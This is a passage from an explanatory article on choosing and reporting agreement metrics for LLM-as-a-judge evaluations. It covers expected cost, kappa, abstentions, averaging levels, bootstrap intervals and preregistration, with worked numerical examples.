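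Linear weights suit an evaluator who doesn't know the cut-off, because rating an *i* as a *j* leads to the wrong action at |*i* − *j*| of the possible cut-offs. The linear penalty is therefore proportional to the average number of wrong actions if every cut-off is equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Two of C's errors cross the cut-off between 1 and 2 and two cross the one between 2 and 3, while all four of D's cross the one between 3 and 4. If the company escalated everything rated 2 or higher, C would make two mistakes and D would make none.

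*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide by 73 researchers to metrics for medical images, generally recommends expected cost over weighted kappa when a model is compared with a reference that approximates the truth. Kappa was designed for two raters of equal standing, and its chance baseline can be easier to beat than always giving the best single answer. For example, Judge D's kappa on whether to escalate is (0.60 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.17, which is better than chance, but its expected cost is higher than that of escalating everything.

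To use expected cost, somebody has to supply the costs, and people may disagree about them. The evaluator can try a range of cost ratios, as with D, which is worse than a fixed action at any ratio above 2. Other metrics also imply costs. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by the average of their accuracies on each class, because kappa depends on how common each class is. But Ferrer shows that this average is also an expected cost, with errors weighted by the rarity of the true class. If 5% of the test items are serious, a missed serious item counts as 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as bad as a needless escalation, regardless of how the people affected would weigh the two errors.

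### Choosing by purpose, reference and answer

An evaluator can choose a metric by working through these steps:

1. Name the purpose. If the judgment triggers an action, write down the costs.
2. Decide whether the reference is close to the truth or is one opinion among several. If it is an opinion, measure how much people disagree with each other.
3. Use the most detailed form of answer that the purpose needs, and choose a metric for that form.

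The table applies these steps to common cases. Each companion checks for a fault that the main metric can hide.

| Purpose and answer | Reference | Main metric | Companion | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger an action; categories or probabilities | Outcomes or trusted labels | Expected cost | Serious items missed and needless actions, counted separately | Cheapest fixed action |
| Replace a human rater; categories | Several human ratings per item | Change in the panel's agreement when the judge replaces a person | Confusion matrix, and results for each group of raters | Most common rating for every item |
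| Rank systems; scores or preferences | Human ratings of each system's replies | Rank correlation between the judge's and people's orderings | Severe failures missed, and bias toward position, length or model family | Ranking by average reply length |
| Pick the best of several replies; scores or preferences | Human ratings of replies to the same prompt | Share of the possible improvement achieved | Share of ties | Random choice |
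| Inform a forecast; probabilities | Recorded outcomes | Log score, or RPS if the cut-off is unknown | Reliability diagram for each threshold | Base rates |
| Inform a forecast; ranges | Recorded outcomes | Interval score, on a log scale for mixed units | Coverage, width, and misses above and below | One fixed range based on past outcomes |

The main metric for forecasts has to be a proper score, because an improper one can reward a judge for misreporting its beliefs. Coverage alone can also rank the model with the worse ranges higher.

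*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an LLM can replace a human rater. It draws a panel of at least three human ratings for each item, replaces one of them with the LLM's rating, and compares alpha before and after the swap. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, which may rise to 0.44, so alpha after the swap must be at least 0.56. The LLM passes if it meets this condition in at least 95% of random resamples of the items. An earlier test, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), required the same people to rate every item, which isn't the case in many data sets.

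Omar and colleagues tried 18 LLMs on 20 data sets, and 71 of 201 pairings passed. The number rose to 95 when each judge used whichever prompting technique suited it best, but 71 is the safer guide because trying several techniques gives a judge several chances to pass. A judge can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when that matters. A baseline that gives every item the most common rating can score well on AC2, which is a fault in the coefficient.

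When a biased judge is used to rank systems, extra comparisons only narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate, as Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. On MT-Bench, they estimate that a judge's preference for models from its own family raises such a model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest to 60%. Correcting for several biases produced a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, which means that about one pair of models in ten changed order. The corrected ranking also needs checking, because they report that the correction raised the scores of models affiliated with the judge's provider, whereas removing favoritism should lower them.

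Picking the best reply to a prompt is harder than ranking systems. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to choose among four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between replies to one prompt. GPT-5's choices achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. It also gave tied scores to about two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with two replies, asking it to compare them directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

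### One correlation under five names

Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on LLM judges and evaluators for their paper on agreement metrics. They classified eleven as mainly using graded scores, seven as comparing pairs and three as using yes-or-no labels. The other three concerned panels of judges or several kinds of label. The papers generally used metrics that suited the scale, but almost never explained how they treated ties, refusals and unusable answers.

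On yes-or-no labels, five popular coefficients are the same number: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Suppose people and a judge both say yes on 40 items and both say no on 30. People alone say yes on 10, and the judge alone says yes on 20. All five coefficients are

(40 × 30 − 10 × 20) / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) = 0.41

Two labels have only two ranks, so Spearman's ranking just rescales them. For Kendall's coefficient, 40 × 30 pairs of items are in the same order and 10 × 20 are in opposite orders, and the difference gives the same numerator. Reporting several of these coefficients therefore adds no information, although it looks like independent confirmation. The audit doesn't show that this mistake is common, because the papers it lists with several correlations mostly used graded scores, for which the coefficients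 differ.

Kappa is slightly lower here, at 0.40, because people say yes to 50% of items and the judge to 60%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using the gap between kappa and phi to measure the difference in yes rates, but reporting the two percentages is clearer. None of these coefficients shows whether the judge is strict or lenient, because swapping the 10 and the 20 leaves them all unchanged.

### Abstentions and averages

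Many judges may answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items in which both the people and the judge sometimes abstain.

| Human | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The evaluator can drop the 30 items on which either side abstained, count abstentions as "not met", or keep them as a third category.

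| Treatment of abstentions | Items | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count as "not met" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third category | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

The first row describes only the items that both sides were willing to judge, so a judge could improve it by abstaining on hard items. An evaluator who drops abstentions should therefore report the share of items that remain. (This share is also called coverage, but has nothing to do with the coverage of ranges.)

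Expected cost handles abstention more naturally, by treating it as another action with its own cost. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) accepts a cheap judge's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a stronger LLM, so each abstention costs one call to the stronger model. It sets the confidence threshold using labeled items of the kind the system will face. This matters because, on prose without a reference answer, every LLM judge tested was confident but performed near chance.

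Averaging can change a result far more than abstentions did here. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, a rubric has an easy criterion that 80% of items meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that 5% meet, with a kappa of 0.2. The average kappa is 0.55. Pooling all the decisions into one table gives a much higher value, which they put near 0.85. (With equal numbers of decisions, and a judge that says "met" as often as people do, it is 0.89.)

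Pooling can even give a high kappa to a judge that ignores the items. Suppose a judge of 100 items always answers "met" for the first criterion and "not met" for the second, and is right on 80 + 95 = 175 of 200 decisions. Expected agreement is 0.50, so pooled kappa is (0.875 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.75, although kappa is 0 for each criterion. This can't happen with simpler ratios such as precision, the share of "met" verdicts that are right. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) restates a proof that the pooled value of such a ratio is always a weighted average of the separate values.

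A third option is to combine each item's criteria into a pass or fail and measure agreement on that. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three levels when a rubric has more than a handful of criteria. Their checklist asks researchers to:

1. name the judgment scale before the metric
2. report only one of the five equivalent correlations for yes-or-no labels
3. report accuracy together with kappa
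4. print the confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall (the share of positive items found)
5. mark a coefficient as not available when constant labels make it undefined
6. state how they treated abstentions, ties and invalid answers
7. report how often each of these occurred
8. report the share of items that remain after dropping abstentions
9. give the weight or cost matrix when there are three or more categories
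10. name the level of averaging
11. give one agreement coefficient for a panel of judges, plus each judge's confusion matrix

The paper's mathematical results apply to yes-or-no labels, so evaluators using ordered categories should also report how they set the boundaries between categories. The paper discusses confidence intervals, but the checklist has no separate entry for them.

### Intervals from resampled items

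Evaluators usually calculate a confidence interval for these metrics with the *bootstrap*. They draw items from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set, then recalculate the metric. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two judges, they use the same resampled items for both and record the difference in the metric each time.

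With only ten items, even the contrast between C and D is uncertain. About one resample in nine (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107) includes neither of the serious replies that D missed, and in those D appears to miss nothing.

The evaluator should resample whole items, because errors on the same item tend to occur together. If a judge grades 100 replies on ten criteria, and misreading a reply spoils all ten of its grades, the 1,000 decisions contain only about as much information as 100. Resampling decisions separately would then make the interval too narrow by a factor of √10, or about three. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests judges on altered versions of the same texts, so it resamples the original texts and keeps all versions of each one together.

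Small samples need more care. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares agreement among LLMs with agreement among human examiners on 15 bar-exam answers. The 95% interval for the difference in alpha runs from 0.03 to 0.76, and leaving out three disputed answers shrinks the difference to 0.06. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations with fewer than 100 items and advises against bootstrap intervals for samples that small. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, selects other methods and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

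Arawjo also found that significance tests on a judge's raw scores can give false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. For many numerical agreement metrics, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a precise judge's scores contain little noise, so even a small bias toward one system can produce a statistically significant difference. The bias can be estimated from a sample with human labels and subtracted. If a judge gives a system's replies an average of 3.9, but scores 0.3 higher than people on the labeled sample, the corrected average is 3.6. The interval around 3.6 must then include the uncertainty in the estimated bias.

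### Choices to fix in advance

The choice of weights determined whether judge A or judge B scored better, and redrawing the buckets reversed a ranking of forecasts. An evaluator should therefore write down the main metric, weights, buckets, cut-offs, costs, treatment of abstentions and level of averaging before seeing any results.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested how well such commitments work. In one task, LLMs looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by people. Some prompts and settings produced a false finding that at least 3% were AI-written. When the researchers ran the same setup on the next model released, the false finding disappeared in 74% of cases. They recommend registering the whole analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterward. Someone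 evaluating a particular judge can't switch models, but can collect new items after committing to the analysis choices.

A longer list of metrics also gives researchers more results to choose from. If two judges were equally good and five metrics were independent, a given judge would score higher on at least one of them 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Real metrics overlap, so the figure is lower in practice, but the objection is still serious.

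Requiring a single metric wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers would still have other choices to make. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalyzes a published study in 3,072 reasonable ways, and only six match the original on all four outcomes. Matching on all four is a strict test, and on two outcomes few analyses gave opposite results. Even so, a reader who sees only one analysis can't tell how much its results depend on the researchers' choices.

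It is better to name one main metric in advance and report the others regardless of the results. *Metrics reloaded* similarly distinguishes primary metrics, which determine a ranking, from secondary ones, which add information. When each answer is a single category, publishing the full confusion matrix leaves little room for selective reporting, because readers can use it to compute kappa with any weights or expected cost with any costs. For probabilities and ranges, the evaluator would have to publish the individual answers and outcomes to allow the same checks.

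Significance tests need a further correction when there are many comparisons. In their study of rubric judges, Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons for each decision model and applied Holm's method. At the 5% level, the smallest of the 27 p-values must be below 0.05/27 (about 0.0019), the next below 0.05/26, and so on until one fails.
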